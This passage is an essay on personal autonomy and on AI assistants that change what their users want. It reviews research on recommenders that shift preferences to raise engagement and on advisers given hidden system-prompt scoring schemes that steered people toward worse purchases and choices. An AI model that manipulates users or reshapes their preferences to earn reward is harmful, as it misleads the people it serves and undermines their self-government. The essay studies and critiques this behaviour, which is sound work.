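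These grounds can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the husband puts the house and savings in his wife's name and insists that she make her own decisions. By Oshana's standard, her position has improved considerably, even if she still wants to obey. By Stoljar's, it has hardly changed if she still believes that wives exist to serve. By Benson's, it depends on whether she has started to take her own opinions seriously.

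Rodríguez Apólito accepts that facing a demeaning stereotype makes a woman less autonomous than one who doesn't face it, but argues that simply recognising it as a stereotype weakens its influence on her. The substantive verdict then applies to people who have too little power to change their situation by thinking about it. For others, a procedural test could still help, as long as it doesn't treat settled traits as authentic merely because they are settled.

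Christman's main reply to all three, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the familiar proceduralist worry that substantive conditions restrict the word "autonomous" to approved ways of life. Proceduralists also fear interference, and Walsh quotes Oshana's own remark that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect a person's autonomy from that person's actions.

Fabian Freyenhagen replies that strict neutrality fails to capture why people value autonomy. He thinks a theory can include some values without favouring one way of life, as long as reasonable people with different outlooks could accept them. Self-respect might well qualify, since a nun, a soldier and a trade unionist could all endorse it. A requirement that wives and husbands have equal power over every decision would be much more controversial.

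Christman made a bolder argument in 1991, writing that for any process a theorist says destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices to come about that way. Mele's exception for people who hire their own brainwashers supports him. But this shows only that someone could choose such a process autonomously, and the wife did not choose her upbringing.

Garnett thinks both sides face a problem. Human psychology is so adaptable that almost any attitude, including deference, can be part of someone's deepest self. A theory that defines autonomy as rule by the self therefore can't deny that the wife is autonomous. A theorist who instead says her values are false has to explain why holding them is a failure of self-government rather than a mistake.

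Garnett's own solution is that self-rule also means not being ruled by others. The wife treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. An armed robber's victim is in the same position. If the robber demanded that he stand on one leg, he would have just as much reason to do that as to hand over his wallet. Nobody threatens the wife, but she too has made another person's will her reason for acting. Garnett concludes that she may have chosen this life autonomously, even though the life itself is less autonomous. Dworkin can then be right about her choice and Oshana at least partly right about her life. Whether the choice was her own still depends on a procedural test such as Christman's.

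### When the preference is for a smaller say

Unlike a taste for Handel, a preference for a smaller say affects how far a person will govern themselves, or share in governing, from now on. On a content-neutral theory, both preferences have to pass the same test to count as autonomous. Substantive theorists think the difference between them can decide whether the preference for a smaller say is autonomous.

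Ana's preference is much more limited than the wife's, so Oshana might not object to it unless the budget controls something Ana depends on, such as her only bus to work. If Ana also let the assistant choose her job, home and friends, and could no longer overrule it, Oshana would deny that she was autonomous, however she felt about the arrangement. Dworkin would still ask how Ana had come to endorse it.

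It also matters what Ana is deferring to. Garnett distinguishes deference to someone's will from deference to their judgement. Suppose a doctor recommends one medicine, and the patient then sees an email in which the doctor admits to a grudge and says a different medicine would be best. A patient who defers to the doctor's expertise will take the other medicine, because she was never trying to do what the doctor wanted. Ana is like this patient if she follows the automated system because she thinks it is good at budgets. If the system merely carries out the council's wishes, and she would accept whatever the council wanted, she is more like the wife. Garnett does not say which kinds of deference to judgement threaten autonomy. A town's choice between repairing the library and repairing the pool also depends partly on what residents care about, which expertise alone can't settle.

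Garnett remarks that someone who decides to sell themselves into servitude tomorrow may not govern themselves for long, but that this is no reason to doubt that they govern themselves today. A proceduralist can say the same about Ana and still regret what she gives up. But acting on her preference may also weaken her ability to review it. After three years away, she knows less about the budget, has fewer friends who go to the meetings, and has fewer chances to discover that she misses them. A proceduralist can object to her becoming less able to review her preference without restricting what people may prefer, because Christman's test depends on a person's ability to reflect.

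Walsh would therefore assess a choice when the person makes it, while they keep to it, and in the future. Her example is a student who chooses nursing after sensible deliberation and is comfortable with the pressures that led her there. Looking further back, one might find that everyone around her had pointed her towards nursing since childhood, before she could consider much else. Walsh concludes that the later choice may still be autonomous, but perhaps less so.

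At each point Walsh looks for competence and for what Andrea Westlund calls dialogical reflection, a readiness to answer criticism from other points of view. A wife who defers to her husband still has this readiness if she can defend her way of life to a sceptical friend, but not if she can only repeat his opinions. Ana might have answered a neighbour's objections well in the first month, when she had recently been to meetings and could compare them with the summaries. If by the third year she can only say that the assistant recommends the system, then on this view her preference has become less autonomous, although its content is the same.

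### Who tells the history

Christman's test requires an adequate description of the past, which someone has to provide. Rodríguez Apólito reports that the person's account need only be "minimally adequate", meaning it must fit the accepted evidence and known causes but doesn't have to be the final or most basic account. This standard sensibly excludes pure invention, but it doesn't clearly exclude a true account that leaves something out.

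Suppose Ana asks the assistant how she came to prefer the automated system. It replies that the meetings took up her evenings, that the summaries saved her from going, and that she gradually came to like having the time. A neighbour who has read the minutes tells her that the summaries left out every speech that changed a vote. Both accounts are true, but she might be untroubled by the assistant's and feel cheated by the neighbour's. Her preference would then pass or fail the test depending on whom she asked, although its origin would be the same.

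One way to repair the test is to require that the account include every fact that would change Ana's reaction. But perhaps nobody could give such an account, least of all Ana, since people often misreport what shaped their choices. Christman accepts that people understand themselves poorly, and replies that his test takes the person's own point of view and doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. That reply is reasonable when the missing facts are hidden motives, but it is less satisfactory here because Ana is missing a fact about the summaries that anyone could find by comparing them with the minutes.

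It is also unclear how far the history should extend beyond the person's own life. Rodríguez Apólito gives the example of a woman who thinks of herself as shy. If she looks for the cause in her own childhood, she will probably find incidents that explain it and still regard shyness as part of who she is. If she notices that many of her female colleagues also struggle to speak in public, she may start to see it as something that girls learn. Ana's own story sounds like a busy person's change of habits, but it would sound different if she learned that most residents who used the same assistant had stopped attending within three years.

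### How much reflection is enough

Even if Ana's history is complete and agreed, her reaction to it may depend on how long she thinks about it, and with whom. Christman requires critical reflection "repeated in a variety of contexts with similar evaluative results". The repetition guards against a verdict she reaches when enraged or tired. He does not specify how many contexts are enough or which ones must be included.

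More reflection isn't always better. Christman himself describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may badly shake the relationship, and he thinks people can also unsettle their own commitments by reconsidering them. Reflection can also mislead people about what moves them. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue, but he is married and devout, and when he reflects on his feelings he mistakes them for a friend's concern for a relative.

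People may also fail to feel alienated because they have learned to discount their discomfort. Rodríguez Apólito draws on Jörg Schaub's work on social roles, which suggests that people who want to perform a role well often treat their unhappiness in it as a personal failing. A wife who resents an evening of serving her husband's guests may decide that she should try harder, and thinking about it longer on her own might only strengthen that conclusion. Other people can help. In Miranda Fricker's account of the women's movement, women in consciousness-raising groups compared experiences that each had barely been able to describe alone, and together they found words for them.

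The same could happen to Ana. Reading the neighbour's account alone at home, she might decide that the omissions were regrettable but that she still prefers her free evenings. After a long conversation with people who used to speak at the meetings, she might feel that the assistant had talked her out of something she cared about. A week later she might be content again. Because her reactions vary, she does not clearly pass Christman's test, but his theory does not determine whether the preference is not her own or she hasn't reflected for long enough.

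## A recommender system that changes what its user wants

An engineer who trains Ana's assistant to satisfy her has to decide which of her changing reactions should count. Christman's theory left that question open, and the engineer may answer it without noticing by choosing what the training rewards. A recommender system, the software that selects videos, posts or products for each user, typically earns reward when the user clicks, watches or buys. A click reflects what the user wants at that moment, and the reward does not depend on how the user came to want it.

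The system can therefore raise its score either by getting better at finding what the user already likes or by shifting the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because the catalogue has more to offer them or because people with those tastes click more predictably. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, can discover either method. Mele's dean wanted Beth to change, but a company might want only clicks and still end up with a system that changes people. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that people's choices are then weaker evidence of what is good for them. The worry also extends beyond tastes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days.

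### Deciding or delegating over two periods

In an invented example, an assistant serves Ana for two periods. In state A, she assigns a value of 10 to making a decision herself and 4 to delegating it. In state B, she assigns 3 to deciding and 18 to delegating. She starts in A. The assistant can keep her in A and let her make both decisions, or it can make the first decision for her in a way that moves her to B and then make the second as well.

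| Preferences used for scoring | Stay in A and decide twice | Move to B and delegate twice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Held at each moment | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Final | 10 + 10 = 20 | 18 + 18 = 36 |

Moving Ana to B is a bad idea by her initial preferences. By the preferences she holds at each moment, the move loses 6 points in the first period and gains 8 in the second. It would gain 8 more in every further period, so it looks better the further ahead the assistant plans. By her final preferences, even the first period turns out well, because Ana in B values a delegation at 18 points that she valued at 4 when it happened.

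These totals depend on the assumption that a point in B is worth as much as a point in A. Halving both of B's values would not change Ana's choices within either state, but it would reduce the totals for moving her to 13 and 18. Both are less than 20, so the case for changing her would disappear.

### A reward function that the system can alter

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general form. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, a model consisting of possible states of the world, possible actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and one fixed reward function. The paper's dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a set of possible cognitive states of the user. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can earn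 different rewards under different cognitive states.

The rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world will be in state s′ and the user in cognitive state θ′, given the current state of the world s, the user's current cognitive state θ and the system's action a. The system's actions can therefore change the user's standard of evaluation.

A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because existing methods for inferring rewards from behaviour mix them together. This makes the model practical but loses a distinction that theories of autonomy need. When the council closed its meetings, it mattered whether Ana lost interest because that made the closure easier to bear or because her assistant misinformed her, but this model would represent either change only as a new θ.

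Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing its user if it changes the probabilities of the user's future cognitive states from what they would have been under a policy of doing nothing. An honest argument that changes Ana's mind is therefore an influence, just as a subliminal message would be.

One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. He rates the first exposure −100 by his present standards and each later one 100 by his new standards. From the third exposure onwards, a system that adds up Bob's ratings gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone. They call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function that the user could come to have.

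They argue that making the user's cognitive state an input to a single reward function would not solve this, because the function would either score each moment by the preferences the user holds then, which led the system to convert Bob, or leave open which preferences to use.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system, and find a fault in each.

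| Objective | What does the scoring | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The preferences held at each moment | Often rewards moving people to preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | The last preferences, applied to everything | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence has even freer rein |
| Initial reward | The first preferences, applied to everything | Can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable later |
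| Natural shifts reward | The preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The preferences held at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present preferences, one step at a time | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence that pays at once |
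| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still move people away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, allows a policy only if, under every reachable reward function, it scores at least as high as doing nothing. Among those policies, the designer picks one whose score can't be raised under one reward function without being lowered under another.

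The initial-reward objective is less safe than it sounds. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them after he would have begun to question them. An assistant with this objective can also cause changes in preference that the objective doesn't count. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a user named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

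Planning only one step ahead would protect Ana, because deciding scores 10 in the first period and delegating scores 4. But it would also favor clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for that reason.

ParetoUD would also protect Ana, because by A's standards the plan to move her to B scores 8 and leaving her alone scores 20. It compares totals only within each state, so the two states don't need to share a scale. But it protects whatever arrangement is already in place. If Ana had started in B, and inaction meant that she kept delegating, the same rule would forbid the assistant from helping her return to A, because that would lower the score by B's standards from 36 to 6.

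*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mentions another candidate, Pettigrew's proposal that a person's choices should follow a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. If A and B have equal weight, the plan to move Ana scores 22, the average of 8 and 36. It beats leaving her in A as long as A has less than four-sevenths of the weight. These weights are hard to set even when people choose for themselves, and here the assistant would also have created the self whose values favour its plan.

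### Which theories the objectives resemble

Scoring by final preferences resembles Frankfurt's test of endorsement. If Ana in B is wholeheartedly glad to delegate, how she came to feel that way affects neither Frankfurt's verdict nor the score of a system that maximises final reward. The resemblance is incomplete, because someone can rate delegation highly without approving of her own wish to delegate. Frankfurt was also offering a way to tell whether a desire is someone's own, which gives nobody a reason to manufacture endorsements. A designer who turns the test into a training target rewards the system for manufacturing them. Pettigrew's worry about a society that produces the preferences it satisfies then applies to the software.

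The natural-shifts and constrained objectives are closer to a historical theory because they compare what happened to a person with a baseline. Two people with the same preferences now can therefore be judged differently. Suppose Ana was tiring of meetings and would have drifted to B by the second period without an assistant. The natural-shifts objective then scores the first period by A and the second by B. Deciding twice gives 10 + 3 = 13, and delegating twice gives 4 + 18 = 22. Delegating now scores higher, and an assistant would interfere with her preferences by keeping her in A.

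The natural path is what would have happened without the system, whereas Enoch's baseline is what the person was entitled to. For the self-starving woman, the natural path leads to hunger. Distance from the natural path also doesn't capture Mele's ban on bypassing, because a good argument and a hypnotist could move Ana equally far.

Carroll and colleagues give Bob's case a different story to show how much the model leaves out. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once the nudges have got her exercising, she is glad of them. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and are at least tempted to let it nudge Diana. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can give both verdicts.

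A substantive theorist could say that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not. A procedural theorist would have to find a difference in how the two systems worked, such as whether Diana could still consider the trainer's nudge and refuse it. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could reliably get all the relevant information.

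### Penalties for moving people

Micah Carroll, that paper's first author, had already tried to build a baseline into training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who started with similar tastes. It made users with certain other tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users away from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region of possible tastes.

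The researchers then changed the objective to reward both engagement and choosing items that users would also have valued under their initial preferences and under their "natural" ones. For the natural preferences, they used those that users would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users' histories. They come from the version in which the researchers had full access to the users' true preferences.

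| What the score measures | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The same items under initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The same items under natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30 per cent of the engagement, but it chose items that users would have valued even if it had never influenced them. When the researchers had to estimate preferences from clicks, the penalised system still scored higher overall. This shows that the method can work when a recommender has an incentive to change what its users want. It doesn't show how often real recommenders have that incentive, because the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement.

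They also admit that the penalty discourages harmless and even welcome changes. Still, a random baseline would be useful in Ana's town. An assistant that summarised randomly chosen speeches would probably have included some that changed votes. If its readers' preferences differed greatly from Ana's, that would be a reason to look more closely at her summaries.

### Preferences about how preferences change

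None of these scores reflects what Ana thinks about being changed. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference that could reflect this. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, like the unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Someone might be happy to end up preferring the automated system, provided they got there through arguments rather than repetition. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn in support, reading him as accepting learning and character planning but not manipulation or induced addiction.

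Carroll and colleagues count it as a limitation of their model that its reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding preferences about such changes might better capture legitimate influence and personal autonomy.

In the two-period example, suppose Ana in A would give −15 to being moved without her knowledge. The plan to move her would then score 4 − 15 + 18 = 7 by the preferences she holds at each moment, far below 20. But if Ana in B doesn't care how she got there, the plan would still score 36 by her final preferences. An assistant that can change her view of delegation may also be able to change her view of manipulation. Friedman and Thalberg raised the same difficulty about Frankfurt's higher-order desires. Preference-change preferences protect people only if the system has to respect the ones they held before it influenced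 them, and a designer who adopts that rule has to explain why earlier preferences should take priority over later ones.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose rules for how they may do so. On their proposal, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of their interaction, within five constraints:

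1. Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is when they look back on everything that happened.
3. Bounded influence limits how far the person's preferences move from where a baseline policy would have left them.
4. Epistemic integrity forbids the system to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
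5. Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

The endorsement constraint is D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl. D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with τ, the whole course of events, judged from θ_T, their last preference state. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would have preferred some readily available alternative. Once the assistant has moved Ana to B, she has no such preference, because by her new standards delegating twice scores 36 and deciding twice scores 6. The constraint excludes changes that people end up regretting, but a system can also satisfy it by changing people's preferences enough that they don't regret the change.

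Inner coherence doesn't prevent this and might encourage it. If the assistant made Ana want to delegate but left her thinking of herself as an active citizen, the conflict would count against it. The assistant could remove the conflict by changing her self-image too.

The epistemic integrity constraint is more useful. If slanted summaries convince Ana that speeches never change votes, they have increased her factual error. This breaks the constraint whether or not the summaries bypassed her judgement in Mele's sense, and no matter who later tells her the history. But if she already held that false belief, the assistant only has to avoid making it worse. And if every statement in the summaries is true and repetition alone persuades her, the constraint may not apply.

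Empowerment, the only constraint without a formula, protects the person less as the system grows more confident about what they want. The system can become more confident by making people more predictable, and predictable users were also the profitable ones in the 2022 simulations.

Only bounded influence directly limits how far a system can shape the last preference state. It caps divergence from the baseline, both in total over time and at any one moment. Kanwal and Tran describe the second cap as a limit on speed, but their formula measures the person's distance from the baseline at each moment, not the change since the previous moment. If a move from A to B exceeds the cap, the assistant therefore couldn't evade it by spreading the move over three years. The formula compares average preferences, though, so a policy equally likely to push Ana to either of two opposite extremes could leave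 the average unchanged and pass.

If the baseline is a typical commercial assistant that also recommends delegating, moving Ana to B may not count as influence. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the limits, and they say that choosing them involves value judgements. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. Bounded influence can therefore stop a system from shaping the state in which the user will judge it only if the designers set a strict limit and choose a baseline that doesn't already contain the same influence.

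They mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period of time. If that period included Ana's time in A, moving her would probably fail this requirement. The change in Pettigrew's activist might fail it too, since he found collective work irritating before he came to love it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

To allow the activist's change and forbid Ana's, a designer needs a test that relies on more than what people thought before or after. Nora Ammann argued for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's values in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, and in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*. Ammann holds that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes without preventing legitimate ones.

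The test is procedural. Ammann suggests that the legitimacy of a change in preferences depends on how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it, and illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Daniel's change is legitimate by this test and Elsa's is not. Finley's falls in between, because Finley never set out to appreciate jazz and the system mainly served a company's interests, but the system used nothing like the cult's methods.

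The ability to change course resembles Mele's requirement that a person can still shed a value, but Ammann applies it while the value is forming. Ana could have stopped reading the summaries in any month, which counts in her favour. She didn't set out to lose interest in the budget, and slanted summaries would have hidden her best reason to stop, so her case is probably closer to Finley's than to Daniel's. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete account.

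Later researchers have used the distinction more than they have developed it. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD partly to avoid judging which influences are legitimate, but concluded that such judgements are hard to avoid when ParetoUD permits only inaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) instructs an AI classifier to separate "value distortion" from legitimate development largely by whether users later regret the change and blame the AI, so a change that leaves the user contented would not count as distortion.

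*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) agrees that it isn't obvious how to draw Ammann's line. It proposes that designers aim for the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to match a user's preferences. A good assistant lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Someone still has to decide which kinds of change are acceptable, but people already do this for teachers and doctors without a general theory of legitimate change, so norms for a role may be easier to agree on.

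They also discuss building systems that treat outcomes under different instructions as incomparable, which would remove the incentive to manipulate users into giving easier instructions. The same idea could apply to Ana's two states. If her assistant didn't compare outcomes in A with outcomes in B, it would not rank 22 above 20, and it would gain nothing by moving her. But it would also have no reason to avoid moving her by accident, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

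Tomašev and colleagues study Ammann's other concern, that AI might prevent legitimate change. In their mathematical model, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, gradually updates it from what the user currently values, and pulls the user towards it. Because the estimate lags behind, someone whose values are changing is pulled back towards their old values. If the pull is strong and never adapts, whole groups can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances.

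In this model, people do better the more closely their values fit their social environment. By that measure, the fox did better once it stopped wanting the grapes, and after a council abolishes public comment, the best-adapted resident is the one who no longer wants to speak. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical claim for the measure and note that resisting a social process is sometimes morally necessary. A designer could use their model to show that an assistant is holding back a change in someone's values, but would still need something like Ammann's test to decide whether it should.

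## AI advisers with a hidden aim

A company that wants Ana to delegate can tell her assistant what to recommend, without waiting for training to produce a way to change her. Businesses usually direct a chatbot through a system prompt, written instructions that the user doesn't normally see. Researchers have used such prompts to give AI advisers aims hidden from the people consulting them. Their experiments on shopping, personal troubles and economic policy show how far a hidden aim can move a preference, which the thought experiments could only assume. None of the researchers measured whether people came to accept having less say.

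### Points for a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario described a user's situation and offered four options, one designed to be the best. For purchases, the worse options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the user's budget, and one with a low initial price and recurring fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking to their adviser for at least ten turns.

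The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. The score-driven adviser had a hidden scoring scheme that gave it 100 points if the user ended up favouring one bad option, 50 for another and nothing for the best one. The tactical adviser had the same scheme and a list of manipulation tactics, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

| Result | Neutral | Score-driven | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
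| Switched to a worse option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a worse option, emotional troubles | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional troubles | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Called the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional troubles | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

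Giving the adviser a hidden score more than doubled the rate at which people switched to a worse option when choosing a purchase, and more than tripled it when they sought advice on emotional troubles. Most people still called the adviser helpful. For emotional troubles, about as many said this of the score-driven adviser as of the neutral one. A council that defended Ana's assistant by citing high user satisfaction would therefore have shown very little.

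The list of tactics didn't noticeably increase switching, but it may have made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among people considering purchases, 28.9 per cent of those with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 per cent of those with the score-driven adviser. Each of the six groups had only about forty people, so the difference is about six people.

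Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. That is slightly too strong, because the score-driven adviser also had each participant's personality profile and was told to consider the vulnerabilities that went with it. The experiment shows that a ready-made list of tactics added little, but it doesn't show how well a hidden objective would have worked without the profile.

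All accounts of the study report a large effect, but they differ on its size. The 2025 paper's abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the score-driven adviser and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one on purchases, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to about 27. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version reports shifts of up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional troubles, and odds of preferring a worse option that were five to eight times as high. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* wrongly presents these odds as people choosing badly five to eight times more often. A rise from 28 to 61 per cent, for example, roughly doubles how often something happens but quadruples the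 odds.

The participants were also judging hypothetical choices on behalf of an imaginary user, with no money at stake. People might take more care over their own purchases, or they might trust an adviser more after using it for months.

### Eight weeks of asides and one open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence in conditions closer to daily life. They built a chatbot resembling commercial ones, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The others used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some participants in this second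 group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. On that measure, the covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect may have been zero), and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

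The covert chatbot had few chances to argue, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. It raised UBI in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When UBI came up, the sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

But the lack of openings only partly explains the small effect. Even for people who heard the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for UBI heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief aside in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion full of information.

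The timing of the measurements favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks. If the effect of the open UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

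### Whether hiding an influence makes it stronger

In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation changed participants' minds even though they could tell that the chatbot was arguing with them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than other participants rated a chat about autumn. This is evidence against a general rule that hidden influence is stronger because people can't resist what they don't notice. The covert version also attracted some suspicion. Its users rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that made the arguments longer or more frequent would risk losing customers.

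Sabour and colleagues' advisers also had hidden aims, but they influenced people a great deal. This is probably because the two experiments hid different things. Someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy expects the adviser to recommend one, so only the scoring scheme was secret. The covert UBI chatbot had to conceal that it was making a case at all, so it could only do so in passing.

The side experiment on social media fits this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. When the conversation stayed on that topic, the slanted prompt moved attitudes about five times as much as eight weeks of asides about UBI did. The comparison is rough because the topics and survey questions differed.

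A better test would keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about the adviser. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. In it, 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell from 64 to 34 per cent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

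The evidence doesn't support the assumption that hidden influence is stronger than open influence. Having someone's attention on the subject seems to matter much more than secrecy. Secrecy may still help an adviser get that attention, because people might not consult an adviser if they knew about its scoring scheme.

Ana attends to what her assistant says every month because she relies on it to summarize the budget meeting. If the company that sells the automated system had written the recommendation into the assistant's prompt, her situation would be more like that of the people asking about fitness trackers than that of the people who heard an occasional aside about UBI. Neither experiment shows what effect thirty-six such conversations would have.

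### What counts as manipulation

Many people would call the score-driven adviser manipulative, but philosophers disagree about which feature makes it so. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They consider secrecy essential because once people understand how someone is trying to influence them, they can take it into account, and the attempt becomes something else, such as persuasion or pressure.

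Guilt trips are an awkward case for this definition. A mother who sighs that she will just spend the holiday alone hides very little. Her son may know exactly what she is doing and still give in, yet most people would say she had manipulated him.

Robert Noggle's account, first set out in 1996, handles the mother's case better. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have better and worse settings. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting that the manipulator thinks is right. The mother manipulates her son if she tries to make him feel guiltier than she thinks he has reason to feel. On this account, exploiting a weakness is objectionable because it is a way of getting someone to make a mistake. A man who frightens his neighbours about a danger he sincerely believes in may be wrong, but he isn't manipulating them.

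Michael Klenk holds that manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it. Manipulation, on this view, requires neither secrecy nor an intent to cause a mistake. A salesman who picks whichever remark works is manipulating his customers even when the remark is a good reason to buy. The score-driven adviser fits Klenk's account closely, because its points depended entirely on what the user ended up preferring.

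The covert UBI chatbot is harder to classify. It argued for UBI to people who opposed it and against UBI to people who supported it, so the merits of the policy had no bearing on which side it took. Klenk would probably find that suspicious. But a particular argument may have been sound, in which case it exploited no weakness and led nobody into a mistake. Barristers also argue whichever side they are given, and few people call that manipulation, partly because everyone in court knows what barristers do. So secrecy seems to make some difference, even if manipulation doesn't always require it.

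### Whether a model can intend to manipulate

As usually stated, these definitions all assume a manipulator with a purpose. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require an intention to influence someone covertly. Noggle requires an intention to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulator's own standards. Klenk requires less, but his manipulator must still have an aim.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote their purpose into the prompt. A company that told Ana's assistant to steer her would also have a purpose. In such cases there is a human manipulator, and the model can be regarded as the instrument, as a letter can.

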